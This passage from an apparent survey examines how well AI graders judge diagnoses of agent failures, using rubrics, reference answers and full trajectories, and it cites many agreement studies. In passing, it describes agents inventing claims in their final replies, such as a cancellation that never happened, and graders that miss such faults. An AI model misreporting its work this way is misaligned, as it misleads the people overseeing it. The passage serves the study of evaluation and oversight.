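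GPT's accuracy was 84.5%, but its kappa was only 0.59. The published figures imply that only about a quarter of the answers were correct, so a marker who failed every answer would have been right about 75% of the time. They also imply that GPT passed about one in ten wrong answers and failed about three in ten correct ones. Averaging the three models' marks gave a kappa of 0.55, lower than GPT's or DeepSeek's alone.

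Agreement also depends on where the work comes from. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best QWK was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. They tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments. The best prompt differed between models, and none was reliably best across universities, although the samples used to choose a prompt for each university were small.

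All three models pulled marks towards the middle, so a ten-mark gap between two assignments shrank to about three. Work that staff had marked below 50 got 11.6 marks too many on average, and first-class work got 11.9 too few. Each model again gave almost the same marks when it re-marked the work. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. A vote among several models is therefore weak evidence that a mark is right. The staff marks are not perfect either, since earlier studies of comparable marking found correlations between human markers of 0.47 to 0.93.

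The lowest agreement was in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025), where five models marked 67 Italian psychology essays and showed essentially no agreement with the human marks (QWK between −0.04 and 0.02). The human marks averaged 26.3 out of 30 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so there was little difference between essays for a model to detect. The researchers also didn't record which of the two human raters marked each essay, so we can't tell how well the raters agreed with each other. The models' marks were useless for ranking these essays, but problems with the human marks may partly explain this. A trial of a rubric for diagnoses should include plenty of bad diagnoses, because otherwise the marks could again vary too little to test agreement.

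AlGhamdi got a far better result. Claude Opus 4.6's marks on 20 handwritten computer-graphics exams had a correlation of 0.97 with AlGhamdi's own. AlGhamdi taught the course and was the only human marker, and many of the questions had definite answers. Even so, the model sometimes gave credit for answers that used the right keywords without showing understanding.

Repeated runs still help find doubtful cases. Deng and colleagues ran an older open model ten times on each answer and sent the answer to a person when the runs disagreed too much. With a strict limit on disagreement, the model marked 85.6% of the answers and got 81.1% of those right, up from 77.4% when it marked nearly all of them.

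### Choosing the form of the rubric

Marking separate criteria instead of giving one overall mark affects accuracy less than one might expect. Corsi and colleagues compared direct marking, marking criterion by criterion, and choosing a degree class before the exact mark. Claude did best with the degree class first and Gemini with separate criteria, while the differences for GPT were too small to establish. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six inexpensive model setups marked answers to Taiwanese exam questions with and without the detailed criteria. As long as the official answer stayed in the prompt, removing the criteria did not measurably change how well the models agreed.

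The main benefit of marking a diagnosis on separate criteria is that the marks show which claim is wrong. If the misreading diagnosis got a single mark of "half right", readers couldn't tell that it identifies the right step but gives the wrong reason. It could still be used to find the step, but it shouldn't be used to plan a repair.

Each criterion should probably be marked yes or no. When Deng and colleagues moved from two labels to five, the model's marking accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. Some of that fall is inevitable with more labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The model often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct, and it could easily do the same with a vague diagnosis.

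Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, had open models mark 631 German students' answers in economics and medicine using mostly yes-or-no criteria, with encouraging results. On 91 of 103 measures, replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt left agreement among the raters at least as high as before. The best was chosen from about 50 combinations for each task, so one picked without testing would probably do worse.

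If partial credit is necessary, its boundaries need to be clear. *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026) describes rubrics with separate sections for full, partial and no credit, written so that no answer fits two of them. A second model checks each rubric and sends it back for rewriting if the sections overlap.

The evidence for writing a rubric for each case is stronger. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested whether several models could tell a physician's reply to a health question from a bad one. They did best with criteria written for the particular question. With broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, they often passed both replies. The test somewhat favoured specific criteria, because a model had written the bad replies to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions. But AlGhamdi describes a medical-school study by Morjaria and colleagues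 in which ChatGPT also marked too generously until it had a rubric for the specific question.

Corsi and colleagues found that a full rubric helped no model and made Gemini less accurate, which seems to contradict this. But their rubrics were each university's own marking criteria, not lists of what a particular assignment should contain. A longer rubric helps only if it tells the grader more about the correct answer.

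Evidence on sample answers is mixed. Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite a study, on the same ten questions that Hardy analysed, in which prompts with examples scored 0.08 higher in QWK than prompts that asked for intermediate reasoning steps. But Hardy cites another in which adding marked examples improved none of the GPT models and made many results worse. Two or three samples that show the boundary between true and false diagnoses are still worth including in a rubric. One might be a true diagnosis in unusual words and another a false one in familiar words. The rubric's writer should use other diagnoses to test whether the samples help.

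A diagnostician can also list every plausible cause and hope that one is right. None of these studies tests that tactic directly, but a criterion such as "mentions the outdated policy" would reward it. Baumartz and colleagues' medical rubric has one criterion for the most likely diagnosis and others for the alternatives, so a student can't earn the first mark with a list that doesn't say which diagnosis is most likely. A rubric for AI failures can likewise require the diagnosis to commit to one cause, or to both if the run had two independent errors. It can still allow the diagnosis to mention other causes that it explicitly rules out or describes as contributing.

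A diagnosis should fail outright if it makes a false claim that would send a developer to repair the wrong thing. Averaging scores across criteria can let such a diagnosis pass. One of Zhao and Li's five criteria is whether an answer avoids contradicting the reference. Contradictory answers scored low on average, at 1.27 out of 4, but an answer with 0 on that criterion and 4 on the other four would average 3.2, above their pass mark of 3. Subtracting points for false claims, as Dhole's rubrics do, has the same weakness when the rest of the answer earns enough points.

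### A rubric for the refund run

This rubric applies those choices to the $8 refund that should have been $16. It defines the cause as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have led to the right refund.

| Code | Type | Item |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Required claim | The decisive mistake was at step 4 |
| R2 | Required claim | The policy that the agent opened there was out of date |
| R3 | Required claim | The old policy's 10 percent rate, used in place of 20, produced the $8 refund |
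| R4 | Required claim | Opening the 2026 policy before calculating the refund would have prevented the error |
| E1 | Evidence | The search results listed the 2026 policy |
| E2 | Evidence | The agent never opened it |
| D1 | Disqualifying claim | The agent misread the policy that it opened |
| D2 | Disqualifying claim | The agent got the delivery delay wrong, or the rate depended on the length of the delay |
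| D3 | Disqualifying claim | Any other cause that the trajectory contradicts |
| D4 | Disqualifying claim | Several possible causes with no choice among them |

A diagnosis passes if it contains all six required items and none of the disqualifying claims. It may use any wording, and it may describe a step instead of giving its number.

| Diagnosis | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | E1 | E2 | Disqualified by | Result |
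|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | pass |
| Misreading | yes | no | no | no | no | no | D1 | fail |
| Vague | no | no | no | no | no | no | – | fail |
| Delivery-date | no | no | no | no | no | no | D2 | fail |

The correct diagnosis earns both evidence marks with the words "it never opened the 2026 policy listed beside it". The misreading diagnosis has both rates and both refund amounts right but still fails R3, because it attributes the 10 percent to a reading error. A hurried grader might miss that mistake at R3 but can still catch it at D1. The vague diagnosis contains nothing false, so it can fail only on the required claims.

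Now compare a looser rubric that someone might write to cover every failure at once:

1. The diagnosis identifies a mistake in how the agent handled information.
2. It connects the mistake to the wrong result.
3. It suggests a way to prevent the mistake.

The vague diagnosis passes easily. It blames the agent for not checking its information, links this to "a wrong result" and recommends verifying "key facts". The other three pass as well, so the rubric can't separate a true account from two false ones. Dhole found the same ties with broad criteria. A quick way to catch this problem is to use the rubric to mark a diagnosis of an unrelated failure. If that diagnosis passes, the rubric is too loose.

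The stricter rubric also rejects two harder cases. "The agent may have used an old policy, misread the rate or mistaken the delivery date" includes the true cause but fails D4. A correct diagnosis that adds that the agent also thought the order was only two days late still contains all six required items, but it fails D2. An error unrelated to the cause, such as giving the wrong day of the week for the customer's message, should not count against the diagnosis.

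A strict marking scheme can fail a true diagnosis. "It paid out under superseded rules without looking at the new ones" is true but meets only R2 and E2. Failing it would be unfair if nobody had told the diagnostician to name the step, trace the amounts and propose a change. Diagnosticians should know what kinds of detail the rubric requires, but not the specific answers. The rubric's author should also decide beforehand how to mark near alternatives, such as a diagnosis that blames step 5 because the agent calculated the refund without checking the newer policy. That diagnosis fails R1 under the definition above, but a developer could still use it.

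Marking a few texts whose correct marks are already known is a good way to test a rubric before relying on it. Lin used the official answers, which earned 99% of full marks on average, and blank sheets, which always earned zero. A blank sheet is too easy a test for a rubric that marks diagnoses. The misreading diagnosis is a better test because it is fluent and partly right but wrong about the cause.

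### The examiner knows the answer

Unlike someone judging a diagnosis, a school examiner has the answer before marking begins. Having the answer made a large difference in Lin's experiment, where models did the marking. With the official answer but no detailed criteria, the intraclass correlation between the models' marks was 0.888. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and marks rose by 7.4% of the maximum. The marks still separated the answers about as well as before on questions that the models could work out for themselves, but the spread of marks shrank to about a third of its previous size on questions that they could check only against the official answer. Because no person marked these answers, the correlation measures how far the models agreed with each other and not how often they were right.

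Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite an apparent counterexample, a study in which GPT-4 marked school science slightly better without the reference answers. GPT-4 could probably already answer the science questions itself. But a grader without the reference answer has to work out from the trajectory why a particular agent refunded $8, because that is not general knowledge.

Having the answer can also make a grader too generous. Deng and colleagues replaced pupils' answers with empty phrases, such as the single word "solution". The model rejected more than 90% of these, but in some of the cases it missed, it took a correct justification from the reference answer and credited the pupil with it. Similarly, a grader who knows about the outdated policy might read it into the diagnosis "did not check its information carefully enough". Requiring the grader to quote the words that meet each item would make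 this harder.

The answer to an exam question is usually more certain than the cause of a failure. If annotators picked the wrong step as the cause, graders using a detailed rubric based on that choice will consistently reject correct diagnoses.

An exam board can also spread the work of writing a rubric over hundreds of answers, whereas a failed run may need only one diagnosis, and whoever writes its rubric must first work out the cause. We can't yet rely on models to do this work. The mid-sized open model that Dhole tested wrote health rubrics that matched physicians' poorly, though examples from similar questions helped. A leading model prepared the rubrics in Lin's study, but it worked from published exam papers and marking guides. A case-specific rubric is therefore most worthwhile when many diagnosticians will explain the same failure, as in a benchmark.

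## Grading a diagnosis against a known answer

A grader with a reference answer only has to decide whether the diagnosis gives the same account of the failure, without working out why the agent failed. Models do this well when the answer is short. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models grade another model's answers to hard mathematics problems. They measured how well the verdicts agreed with those of a rule-based checker using Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa. DeepSeek v3, a large open model, scored 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them. A model about 400 times smaller scored 0.97 with the reference answers.

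Mathematics is close to the best case for grading against a known answer, because each problem has one answer, which usually fits on a line. Chandak and colleagues point out that matching works only if the question is specific enough to have a single answer, though the wording can vary. A diagnosis is a paragraph of several claims, and one of them can be wrong while the others match.

For some tasks, matching an answer to a reference is harder than checking it directly. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, it is easy to look for a loop but hard to compare the drawing with one reference network. The preventive change in a diagnosis is a little like this. Several changes might have produced the right refund, and replay can test one that isn't in the reference.

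### Five steps from paragraph to verdict

A grader can take the diagnosis apart before comparing it with the reference:

1. Extract the claims. List the step, the kind of error, the chain of events and the preventive change that the diagnosis commits to.
2. Match the names. Work out which step, document or component each phrase refers to.
3. Check the causal link. Ask whether the diagnosis connects the error to the result in the same way as the reference.
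4. Look for contradictions, including in details that the reference mentions only in passing.
5. Decide, using a rule fixed before grading began.

The diagnosis that the agent misread a document before issuing the $8 refund still seems to match the reference after the first two steps. The third step shows a mismatch, because according to the reference the agent chose the wrong document. The fourth step confirms it, because the two accounts give different rates for the document the agent opened.

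The first step is easy to get wrong when a diagnosis discusses several causes before choosing one. CLExEval, the medical study mentioned earlier, examined 86 wrong answers from GPT-4o-mini and found the correct disease somewhere in the reasoning for 68.6% of them. A grader who only looks for the reference answer in the text would pass most of these wrong answers. In one case, another model's reasoning contained signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage just beyond it. Automated graders gave the diagnosis full marks, while the experts gave it zero.

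### Cloud failures: names, places and reasons

Matching names is a serious problem in cloud systems, where one program may appear in the records under several names, some with random suffixes. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, tested models on simulated incidents and used a model to grade the diagnoses. Their reference answers contain a name pattern for each component and a list of aliases that should earn the same credit. The grader must match components by name and kind, and may not accept a component just because it appears in the right place in the diagnosis's chain of events.

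Alias lists need care because some phrases are ambiguous. In the refund run, "the compensation policy" could mean either the 2024 or the 2026 document. If the list accepted that phrase for both, the grader could not make the one distinction that explains the failure.

Jha and colleagues mark the component and the reason separately. The component mark combines precision, the share of blamed components that were causes, with recall, the share of real causes that the diagnosis identified. Blaming every component therefore lowers precision. The grader then marks the reason for each correctly blamed component as 1, 0.5 or 0. For example, "The configuration was updated" gets 0.5 if the reference answer specifies which setting changed. A diagnosis with no correct component gets 0 for its reasons, however sensible they are.

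The reference also lists the chain of events link by link, but neither of these marks covers it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) has separate marks for the chain, the place of the fault, its kind, and the place and kind together. The mark for the chain is much weaker than the others because it checks only whether the route exists on a map of the system. The table gives results for each model's first choice, on one system with 24 components and another with 60.

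| Model and system | Right place | Right kind | Both right | Route exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 24 components | 36% | 42% | 27% | 62% |
| Qwen 3 (32B), 24 components | 35% | 41% | 29% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3, 60 components | 4% | 5% | 0.3% | 54% |
| Qwen 3 (32B), 60 components | 10% | 10% | 3.5% | 20% |

On the larger system, Llama 3.3 described a possible route in more than half of its diagnoses but identified both the right place and the right kind of fault in about one in 300. The delivery-date diagnosis could be graded similarly, because its chain makes sense if one accepts its false starting point. A mark for the chain is useful only if the grader compares the diagnosis's chain with the one that actually occurred.

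Riddell and colleagues also report how often a model's first three choices include the right answer. Random guessing succeeds much more often on this measure. The smaller system has five kinds of fault, so three random choices include the right one 60% of the time. Qwen 3's first three choices included it 63% of the time.

### Matching a category of failure

Some studies replace the written explanation with a category, which makes comparison trivial but leaves the grader dependent on where the categories divide. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, studied agents that answer questions about old conversations by searching stored notes. A model acted as diagnostician and sorted wrong answers into three kinds. In a retrieval failure, the search did not supply the necessary information. In a utilization failure, it supplied something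 relevant and the agent still answered wrongly. In a hallucination, the answer contradicted the notes. People labelled 200 of the same wrong answers, and their labels served as the reference:

| People's label | Model: retrieval | Model: utilization | Model: hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 147 | 7 | 0 | 154 |
| Utilization | 16 | 23 | 0 | 39 |
| Hallucination | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

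Yuan and colleagues report 85% agreement, but these counts add up to 176 of 200, or 88%. By comparison, the model would have scored 77% by answering "retrieval" every time. Kappa calculated from the counts is about 0.65.

Almost all the disagreements were between retrieval and utilization, and the model called 16 of the 39 utilization failures retrieval failures. This hardly affects the paper's conclusion that retrieval is the main problem, since people put 154 of the 200 in that category. It matters more to a developer with one failed run, who might spend a week improving the search when the agent had the right note and ignored it. The refund run would also be hard to classify, because the search listed the 2026 policy but the agent never opened it. One person could call this a retrieval failure and another a utilization failure.

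Deciding whether an answer was right proved easier than deciding why it was wrong. On a separate set of 200 answers, the model's verdicts matched people's 92% of the time (kappa 0.82), but it accepted nine of the 64 answers that people had marked wrong.

*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) reports a similar check of a grader that splits an answer into separate facts and matches each with the reference. People reviewed 50 verdicts and agreed with 48, for a kappa of 0.83. But 43 of the 50 answers were wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with people 86% of the time. The sample had only seven correct answers, too few to estimate reliably how often the grader rejects a correct one.

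### What CLExEval's graders let through

M. and colleagues tested four graders on 142 failed medical outputs. A panel of two physicians and two senior interns had scored each output 0.25 or less out of 1 on at least one of seven criteria. The graders received the case, the rubric, the whole output and the correct diagnosis, and a mark of 0.75 or more counted as a pass.

GPT-4o-mini was the strictest grader, passing 47.9% of the failures. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 passed 56.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B passed 88.7%. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small model trained for medicine, passed everything it validly scored.

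The results for separate criteria are more informative. GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, but it passed 97.0% of the outputs that had failed for their reasoning about alternative diagnoses. One likely reason is that the reference gave only the name of the disease, not how a good physician would have ruled out the others. But the DeepSeek model had the same reference and passed only 33.3% of the reasoning failures, so the reference can't be the whole explanation. Llama passed 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses even though it was given the correct ones.

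Three of these models have only about 8 billion parameters, so the rates are mainly a warning about small graders. Two of the four had also written the outputs being graded. Because the set contains only failures, a grader that failed everything would have had a perfect score, and the set can't show whether a grader rejects good work.

### Physicians and models grading the same diagnoses

Grades from stronger models come much closer to those of physicians. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to written answers from clinicians and models, then had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the answers with the same rubrics. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared a jury of models with expert panels on 300 diagnoses, and had a second human panel rescore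 30 of the cases. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) used rubric items instead of whole diagnoses. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of only 0.51, and a later review settled their disagreements to produce a final answer. The paper's measure, balanced F1, gives equal weight to items that a response meets and items that it misses.

| Study | Measure of agreement | Model | Physicians with each other |
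|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues, published puzzle cases | within one point on a 0–5 scale | 87% | 92% |
| Buckley and colleagues, emergency cases | within one point on a 0–5 scale | 91% | 88% |
| *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* | rank correlation with the first panel | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | balanced F1 | probably 0.795 | 0.756 |

Several of these comparisons are biased towards the model. The first two rows show the best of three models on each task, and a user would not know beforehand which model that is. The human figure in the third row is based on only 30 cases. The last row compares GPT-6.1-Sol with an answer that physicians had already reviewed, but compares each physician with one colleague, who may be wrong. The fair conclusion is that, on some tasks, the best model graders now agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with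 each other.

Agreement at that level can still hide a consistent bias. On the puzzle cases, Claude gave an average of 71% of the maximum score, while the physicians gave 88%. On the emergency cases, which used the same scale, Claude was slightly more generous, giving 82% to the physicians' 78%. Adding a fixed amount to Claude's scores to correct for its harshness on the puzzle cases would therefore have moved its emergency scores further from the physicians'.

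The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported raw agreement between model graders and experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one study the review covers, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. A high figure may therefore only mean that the grader had to match just one of several experts.

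### What a reference does not cure

The reference may omit a correct diagnosis, such as one that blames the shop for leaving the 2024 policy where the agent would find it. A grader that can only accept or reject will probably reject that diagnosis. It would be better to add a third verdict for claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. Someone can then check those claims against the trajectory and add the correct ones to the accepted answers.

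A reference can also contain more than the answer. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) grades diagnoses of emergency patients with chest pain against hospital records that list every condition from the admission. Its grader has to identify which condition caused the pain and ignore the rest. Otherwise, a diagnosis could earn credit for naming an unrelated condition.

Graders also need a rule for partial matches. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) tells its grader to mark a diagnosis correct if it is "identical or clinically equivalent" and incorrect if it is "wrong or unrelated". A diagnosis that is right but too general fits neither description, so the grader has no rule for it. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* instead uses a scale from 1 to 5. The right cause earns 4 or 5 if it is listed first and 3 if it is listed lower. The wrong subtype of the right disease also earns 3, and a wrong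 but closely related cause earns 2. A diagnosis earns 1 if it would change the patient's treatment or leaves out an urgent condition.

These bands depend partly on what would happen if someone acted on the diagnosis, which makes sense for AI failures too. A developer who was told "The agent used the wrong policy" would at least look at the right document. A developer who was given the misreading diagnosis would work on the agent's reading, so that diagnosis should score lower even though it contains more correct details.

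Intermediate marks are less dependable than yes-or-no verdicts. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) ran four graders twice on up to 427 answers. The graders changed their verdicts most often when they had called an answer partial, coarser than the reference or impossible to judge. Most of those answers were correct. Yes-or-no verdicts changed far less often.

Finally, a diagnosis may reach the right conclusion through wrong reasoning or none. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening of 50 published puzzle cases, about 40 words or fewer. It still included the correct disease among its ten suggestions in 42% of cases and listed it first in 12%. The cases were too recent for GPT-5 to have learned them in training, so it was probably recognizing typical patterns.

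Some answers match by accident. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) describes five replies to one question in which a model said it had found no useful information, then gave generic tips that happened to contain the right answer. An automated grader passed all five, but human reviewers disputed them.

Grading the reasoning separately from the answer helps, provided both grades apply to the same explanation. Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 check the models' investigations for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. A correct answer was at least 45% less likely when a model had settled on one explanation too early, but appeared more likely when the evidence was weak. The researchers attribute the second result to their scoring. Each investigation gave three explanations, and it counted as correct if any of them was right and as badly supported if any of them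 was badly supported. The weak evidence often belonged to a different explanation from the correct one.

### When a cheap match is enough

A program with a good list of aliases can compare step numbers, component names and fault categories with very little computation. This is enough to count how often a diagnostician finds the right place across hundreds of runs, but not to grade prose. On 400 lists of diagnoses in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, the best word-matching score correlated with a physician's marks at 0.53, compared with 0.74 for a model grader. Asking a model a single yes-or-no question is a reasonable compromise when the reference is one short fact.

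Grading each claim with a strong model costs more. Jha and colleagues needed 250 grading calls to evaluate one model on 50 incidents with five runs each, and they limited their detailed analysis to a few models because of the expense. A grader can save money by first checking whether each diagnosis names the right place, then sending only those that do to the more expensive model. This works only if the reference includes every acceptable place. Otherwise, the first check will discard good diagnoses unread.

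A person should review a diagnosis when the grader marks it a partial match, when it makes a claim the reference doesn't cover, or when it locates the failure correctly but gives the wrong cause. A person should also review any diagnosis that will decide an expensive or risky repair, and a random sample of those that passed. Without that sample, no one would catch a fluent but false diagnosis that the grader wrongly passed.

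Those human marks can also be used to improve the grader. Buckley and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model on physicians' scores for a fifth of the cases, and its agreement with physicians on the puzzle cases rose from 82% to 92%, which matched the agreement between physicians. On a more detailed 19-point rubric, training on 93 scored answers from just two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt was less reliable and lowered agreement on one task from 76% to 67%. A grader trained on human marks also learns the panel's habits, so if the panel was too lenient about vague diagnoses, the grader will be too.

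## Grading a diagnosis when no answer is known

Most failures outside a benchmark have no reference answer, so the grader must check the diagnosis against the trajectory alone. Because this repeats part of the diagnostician's work, studies of how well models find faults with different kinds of evidence are also useful here, even when the models are not grading diagnoses.

### Experts grading models' explanations

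Three data scientists graded the error flags in *Counsel*, a dataset by Pisupati and colleagues, by hand. The flags came from 225 runs, 185 from a simulated shop's customer service and 40 from data-analysis coding. Two open models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B (the second at both low and high reasoning effort), checked each run one step at a time and explained each error they flagged. The data scientists marked a flag "spot on" only if both its place and its reason were right. Grading took them about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and about 30 for a coding run.

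All three experts labelled the first 15 runs. Their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators. After that, each run went to a single expert, and a senior annotator periodically reviewed the work. Experts can apparently agree quite well on whether an explanation is right, but 15 runs is a small sample, and most labels each reflect only one expert's judgment.

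The published counts give these results for each diagnostician:

| Diagnostician | Flags | Right place | Right place and right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |

Pisupati and colleagues report that their best model scored about 88% on location and 65% on reasoning. Those figures match only one part of the data, the 87 flags that Qwen3 raised on customer-service runs by another copy of the model.

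Extra reasoning effort helped GPT-OSS mainly by reducing false alarms. The share of its flags that experts rejected outright fell from 41% to 16%. Its explanations improved less. Experts approved the reason it gave for 59% of its correctly placed flags at low effort and 69% at high effort, about the same as for Qwen3.

The experts reviewed only flags, so they never saw an error that every model missed. A model can therefore score well by raising few flags. Qwen3 has the best percentages in the table, but it produced only 148 "spot on" flags, compared with 250 from GPT-OSS at high effort.

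The experts also had the whole run, while a model checking step 10 saw nothing after it. In one coding run, a model objected to an intermediate step that was reasonable in light of what followed. The models may therefore have raised some of the rejected flags because they couldn't see later steps. That restriction makes sense for a safeguard that has to act during a run, but a grader of a finished run should read to the end.

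The models were also instructed to flag unnecessary and inefficient steps, which often have nothing to do with why a run failed. A "spot on" flag is a sound criticism of a step, but that step may not be the one that made the run fail.

### The right place with the wrong reason

Other studies that check the reasons behind correct verdicts find the same gap, though its size varies widely. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models read descriptions of digital circuits and decided, without simulating them, whether each contained a bug. When the models correctly called a circuit buggy, they named the real defect in their explanation 94% of the time. But the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy circuits and correctly explained only 41% of them.

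The gap was much wider in *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, where agents looked for defects that the makers of coding benchmarks had already acknowledged. Crediting agents for reporting any defect overstated, by up to 54 percentage points, how often they found the right one. A benchmark task probably gives a reviewer more to complain about than a short description of a circuit does, so an agent is more likely to report the wrong thing in a task that has a real defect elsewhere.

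Newer models seem to diagnose faults better. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) planted defects such as a flipped sign in programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, often rejected a faulty program for the wrong reason. Even with extended thinking, 31% of its explanations missed every planted defect and 21% made a false claim about the code. Gemini 3.7 Flash found at least one corrupted line in every faulty program it rejected, and made false claims in 3% to 5% of cases. Another model graded the explanations, so its errors also affect these rates.

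A scoring rule that gives credit for location alone, like the one in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), hides the gap altogether.

Quoting the right evidence does not guarantee the right reason either. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open models on pairs of medical notes that differed by one sentence. In one pair, the faulty note attributes an infection to *Streptococcus pneumoniae* and the corrected note to *Haemophilus influenzae*. The models saw one note at a time, quoted their evidence and said whether the note contained an error. On average across the test sets, 13 of the 15 models got both notes in a pair right less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each note.

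The most common failure was to call both notes wrong. On the largest English set, the models quoted the relevant sentence from both notes in 38% of such pairs. They had found where an error might be, but flagged the sentence whether or not it was wrong. The relevant sentence often names a disease or a microbe, so they may have picked it only because it stood out. Prompting the models to prefer "no error" when in doubt changed how often they reported errors but hardly improved their ability to tell the notes apart. These models had 3 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini got both notes right in 42.3% of the English pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open model.

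A grader with this habit would be easy to mislead. The misreading diagnosis of the refund run correctly points to step 4 and the compensation policy, and a grader who already expects a mistake there may accept any account of it. The grader can guard against this by asking whether the diagnosis would seem just as convincing if the step had been correct. "The agent misread the rate" would sound equally convincing if the agent had opened the 2026 policy and applied 20 percent.

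Mahmud's reviewers showed a similar tendency. Across the 12 models, they rejected correct circuits 325 times, often because they invented requirements or misapplied the rules of the language, and missed bugs only 59 times. These rejections are false alarms when the task is to find bugs, but the same tendency would lead a grader to accept wrong diagnoses, because a grader who sees faults in correct steps will agree with a diagnosis that blames one of those steps.

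### Final replies, full runs and what lies outside them

A grader cannot confirm or refute a claim about something it is not shown, but it can still appear to do so. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated support desk. A scripted agent handled each case correctly, and a program then changed one action to create a faulty copy of the run. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones. Four of the six types of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, left the final reply unchanged.

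A mid-sized open model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. Nothing in its input could have revealed them. Mohammadi exposes the problem by subtracting the model's flag rate on the matching clean runs:

D = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

D was zero for all four types. The model tended to flag some kinds of reply whether or not anything had gone wrong. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund. With the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, it flagged only 20% to 26% of the faults, and D was still zero.

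Mohammadi then varied what the model saw and what it had to do:

| Evidence | Task | D for faults that left the reply unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | about 0 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |

The model needed to see the steps, but its instructions also mattered. When it saw every step but was asked to judge only the reply, it caught all the improper refunds but only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

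Even the best combination often missed one kind of fault, a promise that the agent invented in its reply. Fifty faulty runs contained one, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run. In the original experiment, the step-checking model caught all eight replies that used one particular wording about a voucher, but only one of the other 42. It often checked the steps, found them in order and never compared the reply with them. It also gave the wrong type for 29% of the faults it detected, although some of the types overlap.

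Planted faults made the task look easier than it was. When a real model handled 60 cases, a rule-based checker found 13 failures, and the step-checking model flagged six of them. Mohammadi tested only two small models, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current ones. Any grader that saw only the request and the reply would also miss every invisible fault.

Dividing the instructions among several graders may help catch errors that a single grader misses. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used separate model graders for planning, tool use, consistency and other aspects of a run. Together they found 95% of 281 human-labelled errors and correctly located 86%. A single general-purpose grader found 55% and located 49%. The separate graders also had worked examples in their prompts, and these figures do not count false alarms, so they don't show how much of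 the improvement came from dividing the work.

Trimming the record of a run to save money can remove the step that explains the failure. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), two models assigned causes to 231 failures using excerpts from the runs, and their agreement with a script's labels was low (kappa of 0.32 and 0.24). The trimming may not be the main reason, because much of the disagreement was over two causes that were not clearly distinguished.

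Sometimes even the full transcript is not enough to grade a diagnosis. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes coding runs in which an agent's change to a program interferes with the hidden tests. The transcript shows an ordinary failure, and the conflict appears only in the test system's records. The refund run has a similar gap. The agent never opened the 2026 policy, so the 20 percent rate appears nowhere in the transcript. A grader who has only the transcript can confirm that the agent used the 2024 policy but not that the customer should have received $16.

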